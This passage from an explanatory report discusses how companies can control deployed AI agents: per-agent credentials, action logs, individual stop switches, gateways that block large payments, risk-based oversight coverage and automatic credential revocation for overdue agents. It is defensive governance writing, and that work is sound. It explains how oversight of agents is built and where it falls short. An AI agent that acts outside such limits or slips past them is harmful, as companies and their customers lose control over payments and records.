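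The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test whether the controls worked. A control may therefore exist even if they found no description of it. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. Several products have probably changed since then, so a buyer should check the current version instead of relying on the index.

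Buyers can insist on controls before they sign a contract. For each agent, a company could require separate credentials, a log of every action and a way to stop that agent alone, then test all three during a trial period. According to KPMG, 72 percent of leaders planned to deploy agents from trusted technology providers. A supplier's reputation is a weak substitute for such a trial, since one of the products without a documented stop option came from IBM.

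If no suitable product has the controls, the company can add some of its own. A gateway between the agent and company systems can log calls, block large payments and cut off an individual agent. But the gateway costs money and needs staff, and it can't control actions that stay inside the supplier's system. Strict requirements also leave fewer products to choose from, and a small company may have too little influence to get a supplier to change anything.

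### When a lag is acceptable

Covering every agent would often waste effort. Suppose a company has 100 agents. Eighty can only read public product pages and draft notes, and the other 20 change records or move money. If staff need two days to set up human oversight for each agent, covering the first 80 would take 160 days. A company that covers only the 20 riskier agents reports 20 percent coverage, but it may be safer than one that reports 80 percent after covering only the harmless ones.

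Some organizations also limit what agents can do instead of adding people to watch them. In the same KPMG survey, 60 percent of leaders said they didn't let agents access sensitive data without human oversight. Forrester found that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production. A company whose agents can only prepare drafts may have few people in formal oversight roles, and that could be sensible.

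Strict permission limits are also a control, so a company that relies on them could have high coverage by enforced limits but low coverage by human oversight. A survey that measures only human oversight would make that company look careless.

The results from He and colleagues also give some support to those who think a lag in coverage may do little harm, since the share of reversed changes didn't rise as human review declined. But like Anthropic's evidence against mandatory approval, these results come from coding, where people can usually undo a mistake.

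Harmless agents still belong in the inventory, even if nobody watches their daily work. A harmless agent may later gain a new tool, or its drafts may go to another agent that starts acting on them without anyone checking them.

Delaying controls also carries risks. The postponed EU deadlines for high-risk systems give companies more time, but a company with a long backlog may need all of it. Gartner forecasts that many enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents after incidents, which suggests that some will add controls only after something goes wrong. Building in a payment limit at the start is usually cheaper than recovering the money and redesigning the agent later.

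A company can keep an acceptable lag from becoming permanent by limiting how long each agent may run without its required controls. For example, it could allow 30 days for an agent that only reads public information and no time for one that can make payments. An agent that passes its limit would lose its credentials automatically. Managers could then see which agents are overdue and by how long, which a falling coverage percentage doesn't show.
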